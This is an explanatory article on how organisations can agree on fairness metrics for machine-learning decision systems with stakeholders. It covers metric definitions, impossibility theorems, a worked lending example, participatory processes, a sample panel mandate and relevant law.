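# Agreeing on fairness objectives for AI systems with stakeholders: how to run the process and what it changes

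## What a fairness objective is and why someone has to choose it

Banks, courts, employers and welfare offices use machine-learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, who stays in jail before trial, who gets an interview and whose claim an inspector should check. These systems find patterns in records of past cases and give each new person a score or a yes-or-no prediction. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether these decisions treat people fairly. Most of this research compares groups, such as women and men.

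A fairness objective states which groups or individuals a system should treat alike, in what respect, and within what tolerance. For example, a lender might require that approval rates for women and men who would repay a loan differ by at most five percentage points. The objective includes a fairness metric, a formula that measures one sense of fairness from a system's decisions and their outcomes. The tolerance is the largest gap on that metric that the parties accept.

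Technical experts often make this choice alone. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, count more than 20 popular fairness metrics and warn that people may reject a model that experts consider fair because it does not match their own idea of fairness. Experts can instead choose together with stakeholders, meaning anyone who builds, pays for, uses, oversees or is affected by the system. Affected people are those the system makes or helps make decisions about, and those who bear the consequences.

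### Seven metrics

Hiding group membership from a model does little to make it fair, because other data usually reveal the group. A postcode, for example, can reveal a good deal about race. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such clues redundant encodings. So researchers judge fairness by the model's decisions instead.

In the formulas below, D = 1 means the lender approves an applicant, and Y = 1 means the applicant would repay. G is the applicant's group, a or b. L stands for factors the parties accept as legitimate grounds for a decision, and X for everything the lender knows about the applicant besides the group.

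| Metric | What it requires of a lender | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same share of each group gets a loan | $P(D{=}1 \mid G{=}a) = P(D{=}1 \mid G{=}b)$ |
| Equal opportunity | Of the people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan | $P(D{=}1 \mid Y{=}1, G{=}a) = P(D{=}1 \mid Y{=}1, G{=}b)$ |
| Equalised odds | Equal opportunity, and the same equality among people who would not repay | $P(D{=}1 \mid Y{=}y, G{=}a) = P(D{=}1 \mid Y{=}y, G{=}b)$ for y = 0 and y = 1 |
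| Predictive parity | Of the people who get a loan, the same share of each group repays | $P(Y{=}1 \mid D{=}1, G{=}a) = P(Y{=}1 \mid D{=}1, G{=}b)$ |
| Conditional statistical parity | Among applicants who match on the legitimate factors, the same share of each group gets a loan | $P(D{=}1 \mid L{=}l, G{=}a) = P(D{=}1 \mid L{=}l, G{=}b)$ |
| Consistency | Each applicant gets about the same decision as the k most similar applicants | $1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert D_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} D_j \rvert$ close to 1 |
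| Counterfactual fairness | The applicant would have got the same decision as a member of the other group | $P(D_{G \leftarrow a}{=}1 \mid X{=}x, G{=}a) = P(D_{G \leftarrow b}{=}1 \mid X{=}x, G{=}a)$ |

The names of fairness objectives vary from paper to paper. Luo and colleagues call predictive parity the "outcome test". In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology" across the field.

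Anyone can check demographic parity from the approvals alone, without knowing who would repay, but Hardt and colleagues consider it a poor metric. A lender could satisfy it by approving good risks in one group and people who cannot repay in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. And where repayment rates differ between groups, a lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would violate it. Hardt and colleagues instead propose equalised odds and equal opportunity, which always permit perfect prediction. Checking these requires data on outcomes, and a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so it has to estimate.

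Conditional statistical parity depends on which factors are considered legitimate. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from bail hearings, in which courts would detain equal shares of each race among defendants with the same number of prior convictions. The paper compares this with hiding race from the model, which does not necessarily reduce racial disparities and never hides race completely, because legitimate factors uncorrelated with race are hard to find. It argues that conditional statistical parity mitigates these weaknesses. However, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that a decision maker who picks the factors can game the test.

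The last two metrics concern individuals. Consistency depends on how one measures similarity between applicants, and *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports the worry that averaging over neighbours hides unfair treatment of a single person. For counterfactual fairness, *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) starts from a causal model, a set of equations describing which facts about a person cause which others. The analyst changes the person's group in the model, updates everything that depends on group, and checks whether the prediction changes. The result depends heavily on those equations. Suppose that prejudiced employers refuse jobs to members of one group, who then default more often because they are out of work. A perfectly accurate prediction of default would still fail this test, because group membership helped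 to cause the default.

### One lender, two groups

A hypothetical lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. The share of a group's applicants who would repay is its base rate, which is 50% in A and 30% in B. In both groups, the lender's model approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not. It therefore approves 40 people in A who would repay and 10 who would not, compared with 24 who would repay and 14 who would not in B.

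The two groups have equal error rates, so equalised odds holds exactly. Demographic parity fails because the lender approves 50% of A and 38% of B. Predictive parity also fails, because 80% of A's borrowers repay but only 63% of B's do. An advocate for B can accurately object to the gap in approvals, and the lender's risk officer can reply, also accurately, that loans to B default nearly twice as often.

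Closing the gap in approval rates opens other gaps. Suppose the lender approves twelve more people from B, drawn at random from the 62 it had rejected. Approval rates are now equal at 50%. But only six of those 62 would repay, so the lender can expect about one good loan among the twelve, and the share of B's borrowers who repay falls to about 50%. Equalised odds no longer holds either, because more than a third of B's non-repayers now get a loan, compared with a fifth of A's. The random draw is also hard on the fifty people in B who weren't picked. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds a similar problem with rules that give a decision the same predictive value in every group, because the lender may have to decide at random within one group to satisfy them.

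The lender could instead require an 80% repayment rate in both groups while still approving 80% of the people who would repay. In B, that means 24 good loans and 6 bad ones. Those 6 are under 9% of the 70 people in B who would default, so someone who would default is less than half as likely to get a loan in B as in A. The gap in approval rates widens to 50% in A and 30% in B.

### The impossibility results

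A better-designed model would not remove the conflict. The proof came out of a dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the unequal errors followed directly from the equal reliability. The four quantities obey one equation:

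$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

Here p is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of positive predictions that prove true, and predictive parity requires it to be equal across groups. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly predicts to have it. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. In the records from Broward County, Florida, that both sides were arguing over, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. For the lender, whose PPV and approval rate for repayers are both 80%, the same equation gives an FPR of 20% in A and 8.6% in B.

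Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores. Their first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people in each group who score 70% have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups. The third is that people who do not have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The proof applies to any method of scoring, whether by a panel of human judges or a computer.

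Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace similar conflicts to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. They also widen the result by showing that equal score distributions, equal error rates and calibration each conflict with the other two when base rates differ, unless the score is perfect or carries no information. A longer list of metrics doesn't help much, because if the groups' data differ at all, a model that passes every test on a finite list will fail some test that is not on it, even when base rates are equal.

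The theorems concern exact equality, which practitioners seldom need, as Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Possibility of Fairness*. A gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable. In experiments on five real datasets, they found models that kept false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values within small margins of this kind across groups at the same time. Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. Bell and colleagues add that these conditions are looser than most people had supposed. If the lender could predict well enough to approve 24 repayers and only 10 non-repayers in B, all three gaps would stay within ten points, though approval rates would still be 50% and 34%.

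Better prediction, then, eases the conflict. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) quantifies this for scores that are calibrated over the whole population. It adds up two kinds of unfairness, suitably weighted: miscalibration within groups, and differences between groups in the average score of people with the same outcome. The sum, called the unfairness budget, always equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups divide between the two outcomes. To apply this to the lender, read an approval as a 73% chance of repayment and a rejection as a 14% chance, which are the true rates over all 200 applicants. The mean squared error is then 0.156. Group A makes up 62.5% of repayers and 41.7% of non-repayers, a difference of 0.208, so the budget is 0.156 × 0.208, or 0.032. Because the groups have equal error rates, the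 whole budget consists of miscalibration. A more accurate model would have a smaller budget, but someone would still have to decide how to divide it between the two kinds of unfairness.

That decision is a value choice that more data cannot settle. Better records could show more exactly how many people in B repay, but not whether turning away a creditworthy person is worse than making a loan that goes bad, or whether the lender should accept B's lower repayment rate as a given or offset it as the effect of an injustice. Amsterdam had to answer similar questions when it chose a metric for a system that selected welfare applications for investigation. Philosophers who know the theorems well still disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports that Hedden regards calibration within groups as the only statistical condition that fairness requires, while others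 put equal care for each group first and look at the errors. The maxim that like cases deserve like treatment does not settle the disagreement, because "like" may mean people with the same score or people who go on to behave the same way. Green and Hu reject the framing altogether, arguing that a conflict between statistics does not show that fairness is impossible.

### What else the objective has to settle

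Whether a system is judged fair can depend on which groups are compared. A system can treat women and men equally well overall, and Black and white people equally well overall, but still treat Black women worse than everyone else. Comparing smaller groups can reveal this, but Luo and colleagues note that some of those groups contain too few people for reliable measurement. Curto and Comim (2023), who propose a process called *SAF* for agreeing on fairness with stakeholders, consider the usual categories of gender and race too coarse. They want developers to identify the people their particular system is likely to harm.

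The choice of tolerance, meaning how large a gap between groups is acceptable, can decide whether a system meets its fairness objective. The best-known example is the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the rule as counting a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender falls short of that standard because 38% is only 76% of 50%, but it would pass with a tolerance of 15 percentage points because the gap is 12 points. Whether the tolerance is a ratio or a difference matters most when approvals are rare. For example, rates of 5% and 3% are only two points apart, but the lower rate is 60% of the higher one.

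Fairness constraints can also reduce accuracy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat bail as a problem of preventing as much violent crime as possible for a given amount of detention. The best rule for that goal applies a single risk threshold to everyone. Demographic parity and equal false positive rates each generally require a different threshold for each race, so a court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. In the Broward County data, they found that such constraints could substantially reduce public safety, and that pursuing safety alone could produce stark racial disparities. Their calculation also depends on a value judgement about how much prevented crime equals the harm of detaining one person. These findings are consistent with Elzayn and Goldin, because a particular constraint can reduce accuracy even though greater accuracy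 shrinks the total.

Finally, the parties may decide that the system should not exist. Curto and Comim put this decision in stage zero, the start of their process, when stakeholders agree on the goals. Stakeholders must feel able to conclude that nobody needs the system, in which case the organisation should not develop it. A fairness metric cannot express that conclusion. Even if a court detained equal shares of every group based on predictions, a defendant could still object to being detained for something they have not done.

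### From Scandinavian workplaces to Arnstein's ladder

Designing computer systems together with the people they affect began in Scandinavian workplaces. In Norway in the early 1970s, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Norwegian metal workers' union, whose members would soon have their work planned by computer. Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, attributes the movement to a commitment to industrial democracy, the idea that employees should share in running the firm. The DEMOS project followed in Sweden in the later 1970s, with money from the Swedish Trade Union Federation. According to *Bringing Design to Software*, the project brought computer scientists, sociologists, economists and engineers together with union members, and a national codetermination agreement set out the unions' right to take part in decisions about new workplace technology. The best known of these projects,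 UTOPIA, took place in the early 1980s and gave the history *UTOPIA* its name.

Those workers had a union and an agreement that their employer had to honour. Loan applicants and criminal defendants usually have neither, so their influence depends largely on how much power the convener gives them. The convener is the organisation that sets up the process, and it usually also builds or commissions the system.

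The standard scale for that power is older than most of the Scandinavian projects. Sherry Arnstein had advised the American housing department on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, arranged what passed for participation in such programmes on eight rungs:

- Manipulation and therapy, at the bottom, are not participation at all. Officials use them to "educate" or "cure" the people who attend.
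- Informing, consultation and placation are tokenism. People may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide.
- Partnership, delegated power and citizen control give people real power: to bargain with officials, to hold most of the votes, or to run the programme.

Most surveys about fairness metrics would sit on the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder, and her examples show how consultation goes wrong. In repeated surveys, poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most of the women did not know what else was on offer, and might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was possible. At a meeting in New Haven, officials who had already written a funding proposal asked for a show of hands on whether people favoured a health clinic. People now call this participation washing, which means using participation to make a decision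 look legitimate when the participants could not have changed it. Arnstein admitted that the ladder simplifies, since neither officials nor residents are a single bloc and a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs.

### Who should choose

The people an AI system affects know things that its developers do not. Arnstein reports that planners in Denver assumed residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit, offered advice and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. Together, they dropped the education programme and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This is good evidence that residents understood their own circumstances, but weaker evidence that they would choose well between equalised odds and predictive parity, which is why any serious process includes a lot of explanation.

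Another argument is based on legitimacy. If no calculation can identify the correct metric, people who are worse off under the chosen one may still accept it because of how the parties chose it. Curto and Comim base their process on this idea and treat fairness as something stakeholders agree on separately for each system. But an agreement among the participants does not obviously bind the thousands of people who did not take part.

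Another argument is that people have a right to a say in the rules that govern them, whether or not the rules improve as a result. Arnstein defined participation as a redistribution of power, and Curto and Comim likewise treat challenging unequal power as an aim in itself. This argument is the most demanding for a convener, because a few good interviews might supply the missing knowledge but would not satisfy anyone who claims a right to share in the decision.

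There is also a case for letting experts choose the objective. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that an analyst can pick a conception of justice, such as John Rawls's account of a fair distribution, defend it for the setting in question, and derive a metric from it. In an insurance example, this method selects the metric that measures the error most harmful to applicants. Stakeholders don't have to learn the formulas for competing metrics, and critics can inspect every step of the argument. *Machine learning fairness notions* similarly recommends that domain experts or law officers decide which factors count as legitimate. But the argument has to start from a conception of justice, and experts disagree about that as much as anyone. *Measuring the right thing* leaves aside the debate over which account of distributive justice fits best.

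The case for having legislators and courts choose the fairness objective rests on their authority. Voters can remove a legislature, but not twenty people invited to a workshop by a bank. Courts can protect a small group from a majority that would trade its interests away. Discrimination law also limits any process, because it applies whatever the participants agree. But it can leave a great deal undecided. For example, the four-fifths rule compares selection rates but not error rates, so an employer that obeys it must still decide most of its fairness objective.

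## The steps of the process and the authority it needs before it starts

Curto and Comim designed their process, the Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness (SAF), to last for a system's whole life, from the first idea to the checks after launch. A multidisciplinary development team runs it. Before approaching anyone outside the organisation, the team studies the legal, social and political setting and roughly assesses the harm the system could do, which helps it decide whom to invite. These preparations begin step 0, the first of nine steps.

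| Step | What the development team does | What stakeholders do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Agree on objectives | Studies the setting and identifies everyone affected | Question the project's goals, agree on fairness objectives, and decide whether anyone needs the system |
| 1. Define users' needs | Documents needs and justifies how it ranks them | Explain their circumstances, beliefs and values |
| 2. Start the project | Recruits a diverse team and lists the ways bias could enter | No specific task |
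| 3. Frame the design | Uses real cases of exclusion to question its own assumptions | Join design sessions |
| 4. Prepare data and train | Looks for gaps, past human judgements and data that stand in for group membership | No specific task, though people who supply data should get something of value in return |
| 5. Program the model | Adds algorithms that reduce bias | No specific task |
| 6. Test and revise | Tests each bias risk separately and studies how the system's decisions affect its future data | Comment on prototypes |
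| 7. Launch | Publishes indicators that track the agreed objectives | Help to validate the launch and give feedback afterwards |
| 8. Monitor | Repeats the process whenever it revises the system | Take part in further consultations |

Stakeholders make their biggest decisions at step 0 and have little to do at steps 4 and 5, when the team builds the model. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) found a similar pattern in 131 real projects where affected people or frontline staff had a documented way to influence an AI system. These people mostly took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system and governing it, and less often in developing or training the model.

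If a lender follows SAF, its stakeholders have to agree on fairness objectives at step 0, before anyone has trained a model, so nobody knows how large the gaps between groups will be. They can agree that creditworthy people in group B should have the same chance of a loan as those in group A, but they can't sensibly decide whether to tolerate a gap of two points or ten until they know the trade-offs. It makes sense to choose the groups and the metric early, and the tolerance after the first tests.

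Curto and Comim list about a dozen risks and propose a remedy for each. Companies tend to favour the stakeholders they already deal with, so the team must invite everyone the system affects. Powerful participants may disregard vulnerable ones, so the team must discuss this risk before inviting anyone and get expert advice if necessary. The parties publish their objectives and check them periodically to guard against participation washing. Participation counts as effective only if the system meets those objectives and the participants rate the process well.

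These remedies depend heavily on the convener's goodwill. SAF invites stakeholders to reject the system but gives them no way to stop a company that goes ahead anyway. It is also unclear why a company would take all this on. Curto and Comim point to pressure from users and employees, citing a survey in which 63% of technology workers wanted more time and resources to think about the impact of their work, but that is a much weaker demand than asking their employer to share decision-making. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners, interviewed ten, and found that commercial priorities such as customer value and compliance were the main reasons for involving stakeholders.

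Curto and Comim also set a minimum condition for the outcome, since a process can include everyone and still produce discrimination. The system should at least satisfy demographic parity and avoid negative dominance. In their hiring example, avoiding negative dominance means that Black applicants should not make up most of the people rejected. The hypothetical lender fails both tests because it approves 50% of A and 38% of B, and 62 of the 112 people it rejects (55%) belong to B.

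This condition decides part of what the stakeholders came to discuss. Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds when base rates differ, so the condition would rule out equalised odds before the first meeting. Negative dominance also depends on how many people from each group apply. If only 50 people from B applied and the lender rejected the same 62% of them, B would account for 38% of rejections and the lender would pass. If B supplied two-thirds of the applicants, a lender that approved both groups at the same rate would fail, because two-thirds of the people it rejected would come from B. A convener would do better to treat a failure on either test as a warning sign that the lender has to explain.

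Curto and Comim had not tried SAF on a real system when they published it, so they had no evidence that it reduces bias or that stakeholders who follow it reach an agreement. They advise an organisation to begin with a pilot project whose stakeholders are easy to identify.

### Three practical guides

*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) focuses on whether to build the system, which is step 0 in SAF. Its development took eight months and involved 32 people: 7 leaders of American public agencies, 7 developers and analysts, 7 frontline workers and 11 community advocates. The guide contains 132 workshop questions, 52 of them about the tool's goals and intended use. For one question, participants consider whether they can agree on a definition of fairness for the case at hand. For another, they imagine that the tool works perfectly and say what problems it would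 then cause elsewhere.

An agency using the guide appoints a facilitator, who picks the topics and the people to invite. The group discusses some of the questions, and the facilitator writes a report containing a recommendation, the main arguments against it and the group's answers to them. The agency then publishes the report, holds public meetings and opens an online forum where people can comment anonymously. But Kawakami and colleagues wrote the current version of the guide for agency staff, so the public comments only after the workshop has produced a recommendation. Like SAF, the guide still needs testing in practice.

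*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) is a workbook for civil servants from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It gives the project team the job of choosing the fairness metric. The team assesses the system's impact together with affected communities, partly to check that those communities find its aims acceptable. Once the team has chosen a metric, it publishes a Fairness Position Statement, which names the metric and explains the choice in plain language. The statement is useful, and SAF has nothing as definite, but affected people see it only after the team has decided.

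The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include large technology companies, wrote *Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025) for businesses. According to the guidance, the sponsor of a company-run process can start or end it at any time and use what it learns as it sees fit. Participants can choose whether to take part, but may have little or no control over how the company interprets or applies what they tell it. The guidance also says that responsible-AI teams, which often organise this kind of work, are less likely than other sponsors to have the authority to change a product.

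The guides disagree most about who decides and whether everyone has to agree. Curto and Comim want an agreement that all stakeholders can accept. Kawakami and colleagues also began by requiring workshop participants to reach consensus before a project could move forward, but dropped the requirement after agency staff called it impractical and unnecessary. People with different values and jobs were not going to resolve their differences in a workshop, and the staff thought it more useful to know where participants disagreed. Dropping the requirement seems right for a workshop that advises an agency's leaders. But knowing where people disagree isn't enough for choosing a fairness metric, because the lender has to program one rule, and somebody must pick it if the participants can't.

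### The mandate

A mandate is a written statement of what the process may decide, what it may only advise on, and what the convener must do with the result. Without one, the convener settles these points as it goes along. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, reviewed 56 publications and interviewed 12 people who had written some of them. The interviewees said constraints from higher up in their organisations largely determined which questions were open and who took part. Legislation required some public agencies to use a risk assessment tool, so stakeholders could discuss how to use it but not whether to. Project leaders usually decided everything else, including whether participants had to reach consensus.

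*Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, recommends terms of reference that set out the scope, timeframe, authority and boundaries of a deliberation, with a separate charter for rules of discussion and fallback procedures. GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supplies government agencies with sample timelines and agreements. For the hypothetical lender, a mandate could fit on one page:

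1. The lender proposes to use a model to help decide applications for personal loans. This mandate covers that model only.
2. The panel decides which groups to compare, which fairness metric the model must meet, and the tolerance. The lender will carry out these decisions if they respect the limits in clause 4.
3. The panel advises on data collection, rejection letters and appeals. The lender may decline this advice but must give reasons.
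4. The panel cannot change credit or discrimination law, the development budget of €400,000, or the lender's limit on defaults, which is 30% of borrowers. Before the first meeting, the lender will list the options that these limits exclude and pay for a lawyer of the panel's choice to check the list.
5. Until 31 March 2027, the panel may decide by a two-thirds vote that the lender should not build the model. The lender will sign no contract for it before then. If the panel votes against the model, loan officers will continue to decide applications.
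6. By 31 March, the panel chooses the groups and the metric. By 30 September, after seeing test results, it sets the tolerance or decides that the lender should not use the model. Each decision takes two-thirds of the members.
7. If the panel misses a deadline in clause 6, an arbitrator chooses among the options that at least a quarter of the members support. The lender and the panel will appoint the arbitrator together at the first meeting.
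8. The lender will answer every decision and recommendation in writing within 30 days and publish its answer.
9. If the lender ends the process early, it will not use the model.
10. The panel meets again if a gap exceeds the tolerance or the lender changes the model.
11. The chief executive signs this mandate with the approval of the board.

The 30% limit on defaults in clause 4 could decide the fairness question. Of the lender's 88 borrowers, 24 default, or 27%. If the lender equalised approval rates by approving twelve more people from B at random, about 35 of its 100 borrowers would default, which breaks the limit. If it instead rejected twelve more people from A at random, defaults would be about 28%, within the limit, but nearly ten people in A who would have repaid would lose their loans. A panel that didn't know this might vote for demographic parity to help B, then find that the lender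 could deliver it only by hurting A. So the lender has to explain what each fixed limit excludes, and members should be able to ask where the 30% came from.

The deadlock rule in clause 7 affects how people behave long before any deadline. If the lender decided alone whenever the panel failed to agree, its representatives could get their way by stalling. If no agreement meant no model, anyone who opposed the model could do the same. An arbitrator whom both sides chose in advance reduces the temptation to stall, although members may still hold out if they think the arbitrator will favour them.

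Many lenders would refuse clause 5. A lender that has already bought a model, or an agency whose legislature has ordered it to use one, should strike the clause and tell people why before they agree to take part. A mandate can also be purely advisory, which would be consultation on Arnstein's ladder, whereas clause 2 comes close to delegated power. People can reasonably accept an advisory role if they know about it in advance and get a written answer. Community advocates told Kawakami and colleagues that agencies had a long history of inviting people in and never reporting back.

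The signature matters because the person who organises the process often lacks the authority to keep the promises made to participants. The head of credit controls the approval threshold and the finance director controls the limit on losses, while a research team running the process may control neither. ECNL's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), a European civil society organisation's guidance for conveners, treats getting early support inside the organisation as the first phase of showing participants that they had an effect.

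### What has already been decided

When the lender defines the problem, it chooses what the model will predict. "Would repay" might mean never missing a payment, or paying back everything within five years even after a few late months. If people in B more often have irregular incomes, the first definition will give them a lower base rate, which will affect every fairness metric that uses repayment. The lender also decides at this stage whether to predict default at all. It could instead use the same data to work out which applicants would manage with a smaller loan or a longer term.

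Public agencies have made serious mistakes at this point. Kawakami and colleagues describe how Michigan used an automated detector of unemployment fraud for over two years before the agency found that it had wrongly flagged more than 90% of its cases. A developer at another agency recalled being asked for a model to find fraud where nobody suspected any. The developer's team tried to dissuade its leaders because the model would produce too many false alarms, each of which could lead to an intrusive investigation. Equalizing false alarm rates across groups would not have solved that problem.

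The data the lender has already collected determines which comparisons the panel can make. If the lender never recorded ethnicity, the panel can check error rates by ethnic group only by estimating membership from names or addresses. Leslie and colleagues warn that information about protected characteristics is often missing or unreliable. If the lender kept no record of why borrowers missed payments, the panel can't distinguish someone who lost a job from someone who never meant to pay. The panel can ask for new data, but it takes months or years to find out whether people repay their loans.

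Once the lender has trained the model, the panel can mostly choose where to set the approval threshold, whether to adjust the results, and whether to use the model at all. The lender could in theory retrain the model, but it has already spent its budget, and staff may not want to start again. One advocate told Kawakami and colleagues that agencies keep postponing community involvement until "the feedback is provided but the tool is already created". A late start also pushes the parties towards separate thresholds for each group, which carry the greatest legal risk.

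Some decisions are better made later, since nobody can weigh a five-point gap against its cost without test results. The model mandate therefore has two deadlines, and the vote on whether to build comes before the lender signs a contract. The second chance to reject the model, in September, is worth less than the first because the lender will have spent most of the money by then.

### What the law requires of the convener

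Germany's Works Constitution Act is one of the few laws that oblige an organisation to share decisions about a computer system with the people the system affects. It gives works councils, which employees elect, a right of codetermination over technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the employer and the council cannot agree, the decision goes to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and an impartial chair. Borrowers and benefit claimants have no equivalent of a works council.

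The European Union's AI Act requires less. Under Article 27, some organisations must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It would cover the hypothetical lender if it operated in the EU. The lender would have to describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It would then have to notify a regulator of the results.

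Article 27 does not require the lender to consult anyone or choose a fairness metric. The Act's preamble suggests that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate. The duty to carry out an assessment falls on the organisation that uses the system and applies only before first use, so a bank could buy a finished model and begin its assessment long after the choices about data and training were made. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so a lender should check the current timetable.

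The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, gives participation a larger role in HUDERIA, the method it adopted in 2024 for assessing the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Stakeholder engagement is one of its four parts, alongside an analysis of context, an assessment of risk and impact, and a plan for reducing harm. But HUDERIA is guidance that no organisation has to follow. In Britain, the Alan Turing Institute's *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet (text only)* (2025), developed from work with the Ministry of Justice, recommends continuous engagement instead of a single event. It describes engagement as consulting people to gather insights, with public trust and acceptance of the project as a main goal. A convener with that goal may find it hard to give people a real chance to reject the project.

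Canada's federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that scores a system's risk and places it at one of four levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. Departments fill it in early in the design, while most choices are still open, and again before launch, and they publish the results. Departments also report in it which internal and external stakeholders they have consulted. These answers count toward a score for precautions, and a high enough score takes 15% off the system's risk score. A department can therefore get credit for a consultation that changed nothing. The rule does not apply to private lenders.

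Public bodies in Great Britain have a broader duty under the Equality Act 2010. They must consider how an AI system could affect people with protected characteristics before they use it, and monitor what happens afterwards, as the Equality and Human Rights Commission explains in the workbook by Leslie and colleagues. Contractors that carry out public functions must do the same. The Commission's suggested sources of evidence include service users and community groups. If the evidence indicates that the system is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, the organisation should not use it, so for a public body, not building a system can be a legal obligation as well as an option for a panel.

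### What the parties may not agree

British discrimination law, like that of many countries, distinguishes direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, which is applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage. If a lender applied one threshold to everyone and approved a larger share of group A than of group B, it would not be discriminating directly, but it might have to justify the gap as a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. If it lowered the threshold for group B to close the gap, a rejected applicant from group A with a higher score could complain of direct discrimination, which is much harder to defend.

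The parties therefore face two competing legal risks that the formulas for fairness metrics do not show. Demographic parity and equalised odds describe results, but whether a lender acted legally often depends on how it reached them. If the panel wants equal opportunity, the lender might achieve it by using better data on irregular incomes, choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models, or setting a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds are the easiest to program and the most likely to be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores on a test because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Different cut-offs would be unlawful even if an employer, a union and every applicant on a panel agreed to them.

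This also affects SAF's minimum condition, because if applicant groups have different base rates, a lender might have to treat individuals differently by group to reach demographic parity. Curto and Comim allow stakeholders to question existing law and campaign to change it, but say the process must not justify breaking it. The panel also cannot waive the rights of people who took no part in it, so an applicant whom the model later rejects can still sue the lender.

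For these reasons, legal advice belongs at the start, as in clause 4 of the model mandate. Leslie and colleagues tell project teams to check that their chosen metric complies with equality, data protection and human rights law, and to consult experts where appropriate. A legal check left until the end can undo months of work, as when a proposal for allocating donated kidneys in the United States drew an objection about age discrimination. The lender's own lawyers are an awkward source for this advice. Partnership on AI notes that compliance staff may be restricted in what they can tell participants, especially if a statement could suggest that the company is liable for harm. The lender's lawyers also have a reason to call a doubtful option illegal when the company dislikes it. The panel should therefore choose its own lawyer and ask for each option to be marked as lawful, unlawful or uncertain,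 with reasons.

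## Choosing who takes part

The model mandate gives a panel the power to choose the lender's fairness metric but leaves open who sits on it. In the process that Curto and Comim propose, the development team's early study of the setting and the likely harm helps it identify the people affected. A convener can make that study more systematic by following a single decision from the data behind it to its last consequence. At each stage, the convener asks who would suffer from an error, who knows something useful, and who could block the project. For the lender, the answers might look like this:

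| Stage | Who suffers from errors | Who knows something useful | Who could block the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting past records | People with wrong or nearly empty credit files | Borrowers who know why they missed payments | The data protection authority |
| Defining repayment and training the model | People whose irregular incomes look like risk | Developers, and staff who chase late payments | The model's supplier and the head of credit |
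| Scoring an application | Creditworthy people the model rejects, and people who get loans they can't repay | Applicants and loan officers | Loan officers, if they ignore the scores |
| Explaining the decision | People who never learn why the lender refused them | Call-centre staff | Courts |
| Living with the result | The applicant's household and any guarantor | Debt advisers and local charities | The financial regulator |

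People harmed by the system's errors have the best claim to a vote. Debt advisers and call-centre staff may be more useful as non-voting witnesses whom the panel can question. A regulator shouldn't vote on a rule it will later have to enforce, but the convener should find out early what the regulator would reject.

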